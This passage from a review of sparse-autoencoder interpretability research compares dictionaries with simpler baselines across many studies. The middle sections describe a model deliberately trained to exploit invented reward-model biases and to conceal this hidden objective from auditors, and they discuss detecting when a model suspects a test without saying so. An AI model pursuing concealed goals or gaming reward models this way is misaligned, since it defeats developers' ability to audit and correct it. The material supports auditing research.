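| 55 latents (SHIFT without retraining) | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 latents at the embedding | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 latents | 84 | 58.5 |
| Gendered words, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | – |

The author trained the probe after deleting the words, so the fair comparison is SHIFT with retraining, which scored 93.1% overall and 89.0% for the worst group. Word deletion roughly matches it on layer 1 but does noticeably worse on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, perhaps because deeper layers already encode gender inferred from names and other clues. The tie therefore depends partly on choosing layer 1, and someone with only the biased biographies would have had to guess which layer to use because they could not have measured which was better.

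The rows for separate groups of latents help explain why SHIFT worked. The embedding is the list of numbers that the model looks up for each token before any layer has run. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so a latent trained there can respond only to the token's identity. Switching off a latent for "she" at that point is close to deleting the word. Switching off ten such latents helped the worst group more than switching off the 45 from the rest of the model. The post credits Diego Caples with first pointing this out to its author, and an appendix to another paper led by Adam Karvonen had already reported a similar result.

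Classifying the biographies also took very little from a language model. Using a different model, the author trained a probe on only the average embedding of each biography's tokens. In that run, the probe scored 92.7% when trained on the biased data with gendered words deleted, slightly better than the 89% it scored when trained on balanced data.

The lag here was twelve months, including about three after the author had the result. According to the post, the author found it in December and eventually decided to publish it as a set of separate notebooks. The experiment required few resources, just a list of words and a linear classifier.

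*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress*, which Marks published on 31 March 2025, gives an unusually direct account of why *Sparse Feature Circuits* left out word deletion as a baseline. The concept bottleneck was the only reasonable baseline his group could think of that worked under the rules of the task. Most methods for removing a shortcut need some data in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the task forbade using such data. Word deletion satisfies the rules, but nobody in the group thought of it. The reviewers for ICLR 2025, which accepted the paper, presumably hadn't suggested it either, since Marks described it as a baseline he had only recently learned of.

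### Marks's reply

Marks agreed with the criticism. He thought the original experiment still showed that SHIFT works as intended, which had been uncertain because switching off latents might have left enough traces of gender for the classifier to use. But the experiment no longer showed that SHIFT was better than other methods, and he thought people often underrate the importance of that comparison.

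Marks also rejected the defence that SHIFT would keep working on harder tasks where word deletion would fail. He said SHIFT might fail on those tasks too, if it had succeeded only because it amounted to "fancy token deletion". Accuracy still rose from 62% to 84% without the embedding latents, which counts a little against that explanation, but he called such results very weak evidence. He said that only a test on other tasks could settle the question, and suggested a set of Amazon reviews.

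Marks still believed the argument behind the method, that interpretability is most valuable where no available data isolate the problem. His example is a model that might be following either of two rules: tell people what is correct, or tell them what they believe is correct. If human graders reward the answers they believe, every training example fits both rules equally well. To tell the rules apart, researchers would need examples where they know the graders are wrong, and on hard questions they may have none. A person who could read the model's latents might still be able to tell which rule it uses and remove the wrong one.

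Somebody in the same discussion asked whether this problem would come up in practice, since researchers willing to put so much effort into interpretability could instead create the missing data. Marks had already conceded that anyone allowed to collect or write examples that isolate gender would beat SHIFT on the biographies. He defended the task's restrictions as imitating problems where nobody can get such examples. He accepted a similar limit in his later post *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, where he wrote that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems that people can readily detect from a model's behavior.

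So the reply defends the idea of SHIFT, but the method still lacks a convincing demonstration. The forum post notes that follow-up studies had promising results on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings. Its author knew of none that tried to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as flattery and correctness. The original experiment also gives only weak support to the claim in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that SHIFT can remove a shortcut without anyone knowing in advance what it is, because the people who judged the 67 latents had designed the experiment and knew that the shortcut was gender. That ability would be a real advantage over word deletion, which requires knowing the shortcut.

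### A model with a hidden objective

The auditing game of March 2025 was closer to a real search. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective, and teams tried to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the model and describes how it acquired the objective.

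Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers added the documents to the chatbot's pretraining text, and later trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the chatbot is exploiting these supposed errors in reward models, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in every recipe.

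Questioning the model was not much use, because its training had included concealing its goal. According to Marks, the model revealed it in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of answers to questions about its odd behavior. Adding random noise to its activations, a technique called fuzzing, raised this to about 0.7%.

Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did semantic search. A semantic search engine turns the query and every training document into lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. It can therefore find a passage about reward models that uses none of the query's words. The paper on the game itself reported semantic search as a strong alternative, so the lag was zero, compared with twelve months for SHIFT, although Marks led both projects.

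The two methods may also have been doing much the same thing. An auditor who finds a suspicious latent looks up the training texts on which it is most active, and those texts can include the invented study. A later experiment by Trenton Bricken and others, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarize, replaced the human auditors with AI agents. The agents could find the hidden objective with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. We would expect this result if the dictionary was a complicated way to search the training data.

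Marks counted the search result against interpretability in general, because it showed that training data were easier to understand without looking inside the model than he had realized. But the game made searching easy, because its designers had planted the motive through documents that stated it explicitly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that in practice, the data responsible for a bad motive might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

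### Known and unknown concepts

Three months after the game, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a general explanation of when dictionaries do well and when they don't. Dictionaries had lost on tasks such as detection, steering and unlearning, where someone names a concept and the method has to act on it. They had done well on tasks where the method has to produce the concept itself. This is the original case for using dictionaries for discovery, now supported by both their successes and their failures.

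Their main example is hypothesis generation. A researcher has many texts and a number for each, such as news headlines and their click counts, and wants to know what makes a headline popular. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical summaries of the texts, selects the latents that best predict the number, and has a language model describe each one. Each description is a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks.

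Peng and colleagues report that the dictionary was tested against four competing methods: selecting entries of the numerical summaries directly, asking a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling, and counting short phrases. The dictionary produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Most discovery claims have had weaker comparisons, though Movva had also led the work on the method.

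They also give a good reason why a flawed dictionary can be adequate here. Once a latent has suggested a hypothesis, the researcher can label the texts directly for the concept and check whether it predicts clicks. The latent is no longer needed, so it does no harm if it misses half the headlines about protests, though that would be a problem if it were used to detect them.

The second main example is Anthropic's research on how its models produce particular answers. After a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the next line began, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. Experiments that intervened on the model supported this. Peng and colleagues argue that people could hardly have guessed such mechanisms in advance.

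The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones fits the record well, but discovery still needs baselines. The auditing game was a discovery task, and semantic search did well at it. SHIFT involves both, since a person first discovers the shortcut among the latents and then acts on it. In the discussion under Smith and colleagues' negative results, someone replying to Marks wrote that it was still unclear whether dictionaries suggest better hypotheses than methods that need less access to the model and no large upfront investment. Peng and colleagues don't claim the distinction is strict, and they mention newer work in which dictionaries had become more competitive on known concepts.

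### Explanations written as text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the hidden-objective model again, using a new tool for discovery. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the comparison on 113 classification tasks, is one of the paper's three joint first authors, and Marks is its last author.

A natural language autoencoder also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of text. It starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and returns an activation $R(z)$. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

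$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 .$$

As with a sparse autoencoder, training needs no concept labels, and the reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. The researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model, because some runs without this step produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Their explanations often contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur across several tokens.

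For the audit, they used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the hidden-objective model. Depending on the condition, the agent could also use the natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search engine for the training data. Both autoencoders had been trained only on generic text, without the invented documents.

| Training data the agent could search | Without the new tool | With the new tool |
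|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% of audits won, even with other interpretability tools | 12% to 15% won |
| Pretraining text only | Search alone did well | No benefit |
| Pretraining text and all later training data | Worse than with pretraining text only | Better than without it |

The win rates in the first row come from Anthropic's announcement. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

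Search worked best when the agent had less data. An agent with all the data assumed that a bad motive must come from the later training stages and mostly looked there. When it had only the pretraining text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and the new tool was almost a distraction.

Where search was impossible, the new tool succeeded at least four times as often as the alternatives, but it still failed in about six out of seven audits. Parts of the setup also favored it. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study, while the sparse autoencoder had to learn everything from generic text. This advantage is realistic, because developers auditing their own model could also start from a copy. The choice of layer is harder to defend as a simulation of a blind search,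 because earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model bias at that layer. The output of autoencoders trained deeper in the model described specific habits but never mentioned reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued.

In another experiment, they turned the verbalizer into a model that answers questions about activations. Training a model to reproduce the text that came before an activation often prepared it for this task just as well and took less compute. They concluded that their own method was not currently the most practical choice for this.

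The comparison is less complete for the most prominent use, detecting when a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it. According to Anthropic, explanations suggested such suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that this measure rose and fell as expected when they made prompts more realistic or steered the model. They acknowledge that a linear probe might detect the same thing, as might asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They argue that a model asked afterwards could lie, or work out the answer from clues it had not put together earlier. That is a reason to distrust the model's answer, but it doesn't apply to a probe. To steer the model, they had computed a direction by subtracting its activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a prompt announcing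 a test. That direction could also have served as a simple detector to compare with the explanations, but the paper describes using it only for steering.

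## Automated explanation scores and the test against random networks

An auditor who searches a dictionary for a hidden objective mostly reads labels. People can't write millions of labels, so language models write them and other language models check them. Researchers average the results of these checks into an automated explanation score, which many papers have used as evidence that a dictionary is interpretable. The score means little unless researchers also measure what a dictionary scores on a random network, which has learned nothing for it to find.

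### How a latent gets its label and its score

The scoring method that Cunningham and colleagues borrowed in 2023 asked a model to predict how active a latent would be on each token. Many later versions only ask whether the latent is active at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical one:

1. They picked 200 latents at random, leaving out those that are almost never active.
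2. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the texts on which it is most active, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description.
3. They assembled 100 test texts. Half activate the latent, at varying strengths, and the other half are random texts that don't.
4. A separate GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the description and the texts, guessed which texts activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a harder version, in which the judge estimates how strongly each text activates the latent and the score is a rank correlation.

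A high score on the yes-or-no test is less impressive than it looks, because half of the texts in the test activate the latent. Suppose only one ordinary text in a thousand does. With the label, the judge correctly accepts 90% of the texts that activate the latent and wrongly accepts 10% of the others, for a score of 0.90. In 100,000 ordinary texts, the judge would correctly accept 90 and wrongly accept 9,990, so fewer than 1% of the texts it accepted would activate the latent.

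In August 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described two tests in which the possible answers are harder to tell apart. In one, Claude wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm, and as little as possible otherwise. When only one sentence of a pair activated a latent, Claude saw other texts that activate the latent and had to pick that sentence. The team had often found that a latent for flowers, say, was active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In the other test, Claude saw examples for two latents and had to decide which one a new text would activate.

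From many candidate metrics, the team kept those that improved as training loss fell, because earlier experiments had convinced them that lower loss meant better latents. This is a sensible way to find a low-noise metric, but metrics chosen this way can't provide independent evidence that lower loss makes latents more interpretable.

### A few unreadable latents can do most of the work

The average score can also be high when the latents that matter most are unreadable. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a dictionary with $M$ latents for activations of $N$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $N$. In this dictionary, $N$ unreadable latents do all the reconstruction, and each of the others detects one specific pair of neighboring tokens. The average score is excellent because the token pairs are easy to label. With 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584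 numbers, 97% of the latents would be easy to label.

The usual sparsity figure would expose that dictionary, because thousands of latents are active at once. A milder case would escape notice. Suppose 100 latents are active on each token. Thirty of them are always the same unreadable ones, and the other 70 come from a pool of 131,042 readable ones. If $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$ and $p_i$ the share of tokens on which it is active, the ordinary average and DeepMind's frequency-weighted average are

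$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

If readable latents score 1 and unreadable ones score 0, the ordinary average is 0.9998 and the weighted average is 0.70. The denominator $\sum_i p_i$ is L0, so the weighted average describes the latents a reader would see on a typical token.

When the DeepMind team compared several designs, the ordinary average showed no clear pattern, but the weighted average showed that most designs became less readable as more latents were active per token. Frequent latents were also less readable than rare ones at every level of sparsity.

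An L0 penalty does not discourage very frequent latents. It is the same for one latent active on half of all tokens and another that is never active as for two latents active on a quarter each. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, so the uneven pair receives a larger penalty. This largely removed latents active on more than about 10% of tokens, with slightly worse reconstruction, and the weighted score tended to improve. The researchers were unsure whether this was real progress, because training might have split each unreadable latent into several rarer ones that were just as unreadable.

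The team recommends reporting both averages, which seems right to me. A latent that matters for safety might be active on one token in a million, and its label would then barely affect the weighted score.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A null baseline is the same analysis run on something random or untrained. For their 2023 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues built a dictionary for a copy of their one-layer model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the tokens in the text provide, and invited readers to check this by browsing the latents.

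In January 2025, other researchers ran a much larger test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, a version with all-random weights, and a version that kept only the trained token embeddings. They trained dictionaries on every version and scored 100 latents from each.

In many settings, the trained and random models got similar explanation scores and similar reconstruction scores. The results were much the same when the researchers trained the dictionaries on ten times as much text, which they tried on two models. For the 1-billion-parameter model, even tiny dictionaries that reconstructed activations much worse got similar explanation scores.

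Individual latents suggest why. One from an untrained model was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasives or vehicle documents. Another, from a model with random weights, was active on "lat" in both a *Los Angeles Times* web address and the surname Dovlatov. A random network still gives a token the same embedding each time it appears, so a dictionary can find latents for single tokens, which are the easiest to label, even if the network has learned nothing.

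Random layers don't have to destroy this structure. If an activation is a sparse mixture $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. In small experiments, random layers even seemed to make their inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely. The researchers did not determine which explanation matters most.

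They did find a measurement that separated trained from random networks, the entropy of the tokens on which a latent is active. This entropy is zero for a latent that responds to one token and high for one that responds to many. In random versions of the largest model, latents with high entropy tended to get poor explanation scores. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

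The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on the average explanation score, but the researchers said it does not rule out that dictionaries learn more from trained models than from random ones. One critic noted that Anthropic had used the same control in 2023, and gave the example of a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, which the critic would not expect in a random network. Tasks with known answers can also distinguish trained networks from random ones, as the board-game tests of 2024 did.

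Julius Adebayo and colleagues had used the same idea in 2018 to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned.

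Guided backpropagation dates from December 2014, almost four years before it was tested against random networks. For dictionaries, there was no lag if Anthropic's 2023 control counts; otherwise the lag was fifteen months, from that paper to the larger comparison. That is quicker, but the test was already five years old when the first dictionaries for language models appeared. Failing the test is also less damaging for dictionaries than for saliency maps. A saliency method that ignores the weights fails at its only purpose, whereas a new dictionary trained on a random network should find whatever structure the token embeddings provide.

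### Known features and partly random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. In work first published in February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents, one for each direction, and the right sparsity. Two of the four designs they tested, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, are newer than those of mid-2024. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens rather than on each token, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

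| Design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With features of unequal frequency, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can do this despite poor recovery because the most common 9% of features in this setup produce about 59% of all feature activations. The dictionaries found almost only common features.

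The test may pack features more tightly than a real model does. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' formula for the number of dimensions needed to recover sparse features, which leaves out constant factors, gives $20 \times \ln(3200/20) \approx 102$ here, and the artificial activations have 100. Their example for a language model needed about 920 dimensions out of roughly 4,000. TopK's near-perfect result shows that recovery was possible when all features were equally common, so the other designs failed there because of their training. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test, with correlated features, would only be harder. Correlations may make recovery harder, but real models could also have more spare dimensions, which would make it easier.

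They also trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, keeping part of each dictionary frozen at its random starting values. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. The table shows the results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma. Detection is accuracy using the best latent or the best five. Editing is the RAVEL test, which measures whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others.

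| What stayed random | Variance explained | Detection, one latent | Detection, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Latent directions, partly | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Latent directions, fully | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the paper, the baselines match trained dictionaries, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each baseline score comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure, and no single baseline did well on every measure. Across all the models and layers in the main comparison, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

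Detection and explanation scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the relevant null baseline is the random encoder. It did worse than the trained dictionary on detection, and only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7. Its score of 0.64 is still high for random weights, since guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck.

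The partly random directions came close to the trained dictionary on explanation scores, with 0.88 against 0.90, but they had considerable freedom to learn. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $r$. At that limit, a direction has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ can be any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can therefore give a latent a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The researchers calculate that such a latent will almost never line up exactly with a given feature. That is correct, but partial alignment could be enough for a good score.

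The editing results for the later Gemma layer and for Llama are not informative, because even trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, about what an edit that changes nothing would score.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of dictionaries. I think the numbers support a narrower claim than "match" implies. Training usually helps, but surprisingly little on several standard measures.

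### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and others released in December 2024, was meant to give researchers a common set of tests. It includes explanation scores, detection with a few latents, RAVEL and two tests based on SHIFT, the method for removing a gender shortcut. Spurious correlation removal trains deliberately biased probes and measures how much of the bias disappears when the relevant latents are switched off. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one class damages the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

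Chanin's 2026 audit first scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of these scores, the scores of two single runs have to differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the difference is reliable.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
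| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Detection on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.02 gap in explanation scores between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and partly random dictionaries is barely large enough to count, and it comes from single runs.

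The two tests based on SHIFT had a more basic fault. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer, which would make an untrained dictionary look better than a trained one. The spurious correlation removal score fell for two of the four dictionaries even at the test's standard setting of 10 latents.

Chanin then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained with three random seeds, because researchers often have to choose between dictionaries that are about this similar. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were ordinary reconstruction metrics. On several others, including single-latent detection with the original five datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who used only one seed could easily have published an improvement that was due to chance.

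The most reliable test was Kantamneni and colleagues', which used 113 datasets. Chanin could not check explanation scores against known answers because the artificial features used in that part of the audit have no text to describe.

### One direction that dominates the variance

Reconstruction scores are less noisy, but they can also mislead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the enormous values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at a few positions in a text. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A method that records one number per token can therefore explain up to 99.9% of the variance.

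Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{error outside that direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w}.$$

For Qwen, the reported error has to be multiplied by about 890.

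The dominant direction also distorts rankings of which latents matter most. Suppose the required activation is $(12, 0)$. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ can produce it at strength 12. Two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ can produce it at strength 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing one of the pair leaves a large error in the second coordinate, so that latent looks very important, but another training run may use a different pair. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run that differed only in its random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

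The L1 penalty in the original design discourages the pair because its strengths add up to 20 instead of 12. TopK has no such penalty. When Delisle and Tan added a small one to TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. They also proposed removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share to between 73% and 99.5%.

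This fault does not explain why dictionaries did worse than probes and prompts. AxBench, Kantamneni et al., and DeepMind all used Gemma 2, where the most important latents mostly recurred anyway. Gemma Scope's reported error was also nearly right. Removing the dominant direction changed average classification accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model tested.

### Evidence that many latents recur

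Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries do find something stable. They assume that a model builds each activation from a few directions, or features, on one fixed list. They prove that, under this assumption, a sufficiently accurate dictionary recovers the most common features first, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. The same latents should then appear in dictionaries of different sizes and in dictionaries trained on different texts.

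They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For PCA, the baseline, the figure never exceeded 15%, and the median was 1%.

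The theory also predicts that a broad latent that splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary should return in an even larger one. Peng and colleagues found examples, including a latent for the initial letter "a". The dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so part of the splitting that earlier researchers saw may have come from making dictionaries too sparse.

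These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latents are arbitrary, at least in embedding models. But recurrence also needs to be tested against a strong null baseline, and PCA is a fairly weak one. Dictionaries trained on a random network would probably share many single-token latents too, because the token embeddings don't change with the text. Two dictionaries can also share a direction that the model never uses.

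The theory is compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, where dictionaries also found the common features first. But the proof applies only to dictionaries whose error is close to the lowest possible. The dictionaries in the test left 29% of the variance unexplained, although the true directions could have reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. If training falls short in the same way on real models, stable features could exist and still be missing from the dictionaries people use.

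## Which explanations of the delay fit the cases

Ten claims made for sparse autoencoders provide a rough test of the explanations for why comparisons with simpler methods came late. For each claim, a simpler method could have done the same job. The lag is the time from the month of the claim to the month of the first published comparison. "Same work" means the people who made the claim reported the comparison with it.

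| Claim | Date | Simple baseline | First comparison | Lag in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting latents erases a concept with few side effects | September 2023 | Difference in means | Same work | 0 | Fewer side effects, thoroughness unmeasured |
| Latents allow precise edits | September 2023 | Linear probe | February 2024 | 5 | Level or slightly behind |
| Latents are easier to read than neurons | October 2023 | Neurons | Same work | 0 | Latents won, but reopened in 2026 |
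| Latents reflect what a model has learned | October 2023 | Random network | Same work, then a large test in January 2025 | 0 or 15 | Similar explanation scores, differences elsewhere |
| Latents can monitor text for a chosen concept | October 2023 | Linear probe | October 2024 | 12 | Small gain on one task, no consistent gain on 113 |
| Switching off latents removes a gender shortcut | March 2024 | Deleting gendered words | March 2025 | 12 | About level |
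| Latents can steer a large model | May 2024 | Difference in means | Same work | 0 | Latents won five small cases and tied two |
| Latents can steer a large model | May 2024 | Prompting | January 2025 | 8 | Prompting won easily |
| A dictionary helps find a hidden objective | March 2025 | Semantic search | Same work | 0 | Both worked |
| A dictionary suggests hypotheses about texts | 2025 | Asking a language model | Same work | 0 | Dictionary won |

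Six of the ten comparisons were published with the claim they tested, so researchers did not neglect baselines in general. The other four followed five to twelve months later. The dictionary won four of the six immediate comparisons but clearly won none of the later ones. This could happen without bad faith, because people tend to publish a claim after their own comparison has gone well. They also have little reason to make the baseline as strong as possible. In Anthropic's steering test, for example, the difference-in-means baseline was computed from only one or two examples.

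The table's ten rows are too few for statistics, and some entries depend on judgment, such as the date from which to measure the delay for steering. The table is more useful alongside what participants said afterwards. The fullest account is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had changed course.

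### Demonstrations and publicity

The lags don't fit the explanation that striking demonstrations kept people from asking for comparisons, since the most striking demonstrations should then have had the longest lags. Anthropic's team tested steering with latents, which the public could try in Golden Gate Claude, against the difference in means at once, and the comparison with prompting took eight months. SHIFT, a method for removing a gender shortcut, had no public chatbot, yet the comparison with word deletion took a year. Linear probes were also already missing from the papers of autumn 2023, seven months before Golden Gate Claude.

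Publicity may even have shortened one delay. AxBench tested steering soon after Anthropic had made the technique famous, although the timing is only circumstantial evidence about why Wu and colleagues chose it.

In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability blamed prestige instead. The commenter criticized a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah and called the outcome foreseeable. This is a critic's opinion, not a first-hand account from someone who left out a probe. Deference could explain why so many people took up dictionary learning, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's own team tried one simple baseline for steering and not the other.

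### Cost and peer review

The cost of training sparse autoencoders explains part of the delay for researchers outside industry labs, who had to wait for Gemma Scope. The evidence is fairly direct, because Lieberum and colleagues described the problem when they released Gemma Scope.

But cost doesn't explain why laboratories left out probes, or why it took a year for someone to try deleting pronouns, a test that needs little compute. It doesn't explain the first papers either, because Cunningham and colleagues worked on a model small enough for outsiders to use. Cost mostly determined who could run comparisons and had less effect on which ones they chose.

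Whether papers were peer reviewed does not explain the delay any better. The reviewed papers did not have clearly better simple baselines than Anthropic's unreviewed papers, as they should have if reviewers had been enforcing them. Acceptance decisions are only circumstantial evidence, but they show that papers could be published without these baselines.

### The appeal of working without labels

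Researchers wanted a method that needs no labels, so a baseline that needs them seemed irrelevant. *Sparse Feature Circuits* provides direct evidence for this explanation, since it gives the need for labels as a reason for rejecting supervised methods. Anthropic's team also cited this need when arguing for dictionaries over probes.

If this explanation is right, comparisons with methods that need no labelled examples should have come early, and comparisons with methods that need them should have come late. Researchers immediately tried neurons, random networks and semantic search, none of which needs labelled examples. They took a year to try the probe for monitoring, which does need them.

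The need for labelled examples doesn't explain why prompting and word deletion were delayed. Both need only someone who can name the concept, yet they took eight and twelve months to be included as baselines. The difference in means doesn't fit this explanation either, since it needs labels but two teams included it immediately, both times in an appendix.

Prompting and word deletion also both work without reading or editing activations. A team that sees its problem as finding good directions in activation space will naturally compare ways of finding directions, and may never think of using a written instruction. Marks's account of SHIFT supports this explanation, since nobody in his group had thought of word deletion. For prompting, the same explanation is only a guess. Semantic search doesn't use activations either, and the auditing team included it from the start, but that was in March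 2025, two months after AxBench.

### No agreed measure of progress

Another possible explanation is that researchers had no agreed task for comparisons. Some of the evidence dates from the boom itself. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) complained that a model running on a dictionary's reconstruction usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He thought many people outside the field didn't realize this, partly because most papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 even though it is much worse.

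Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on dictionaries, largely agreed. He suggested adding a second measure of dictionary quality, how fully people can explain when a latent is active. Neel Nanda was less confident, replying, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality." Both measures describe the dictionary itself rather than anything a user might do with it.

The later accounts agree. Nanda and colleagues write that they took up dictionaries because these might make any activation readable, which would have made much other work easier. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they had learned little about whether this was possible. They had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but could not say how low the error had to be or what a given improvement meant. They now think they made significant tactical errors and could have moved much faster by measuring their progress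 on tasks.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) told the same story about the first half of 2024. The team could improve a number, but it was unclear whether doing so helped. Things changed when the researchers stopped asking whether they were on track to break a model into readable parts and started asking what they could do with the technique.

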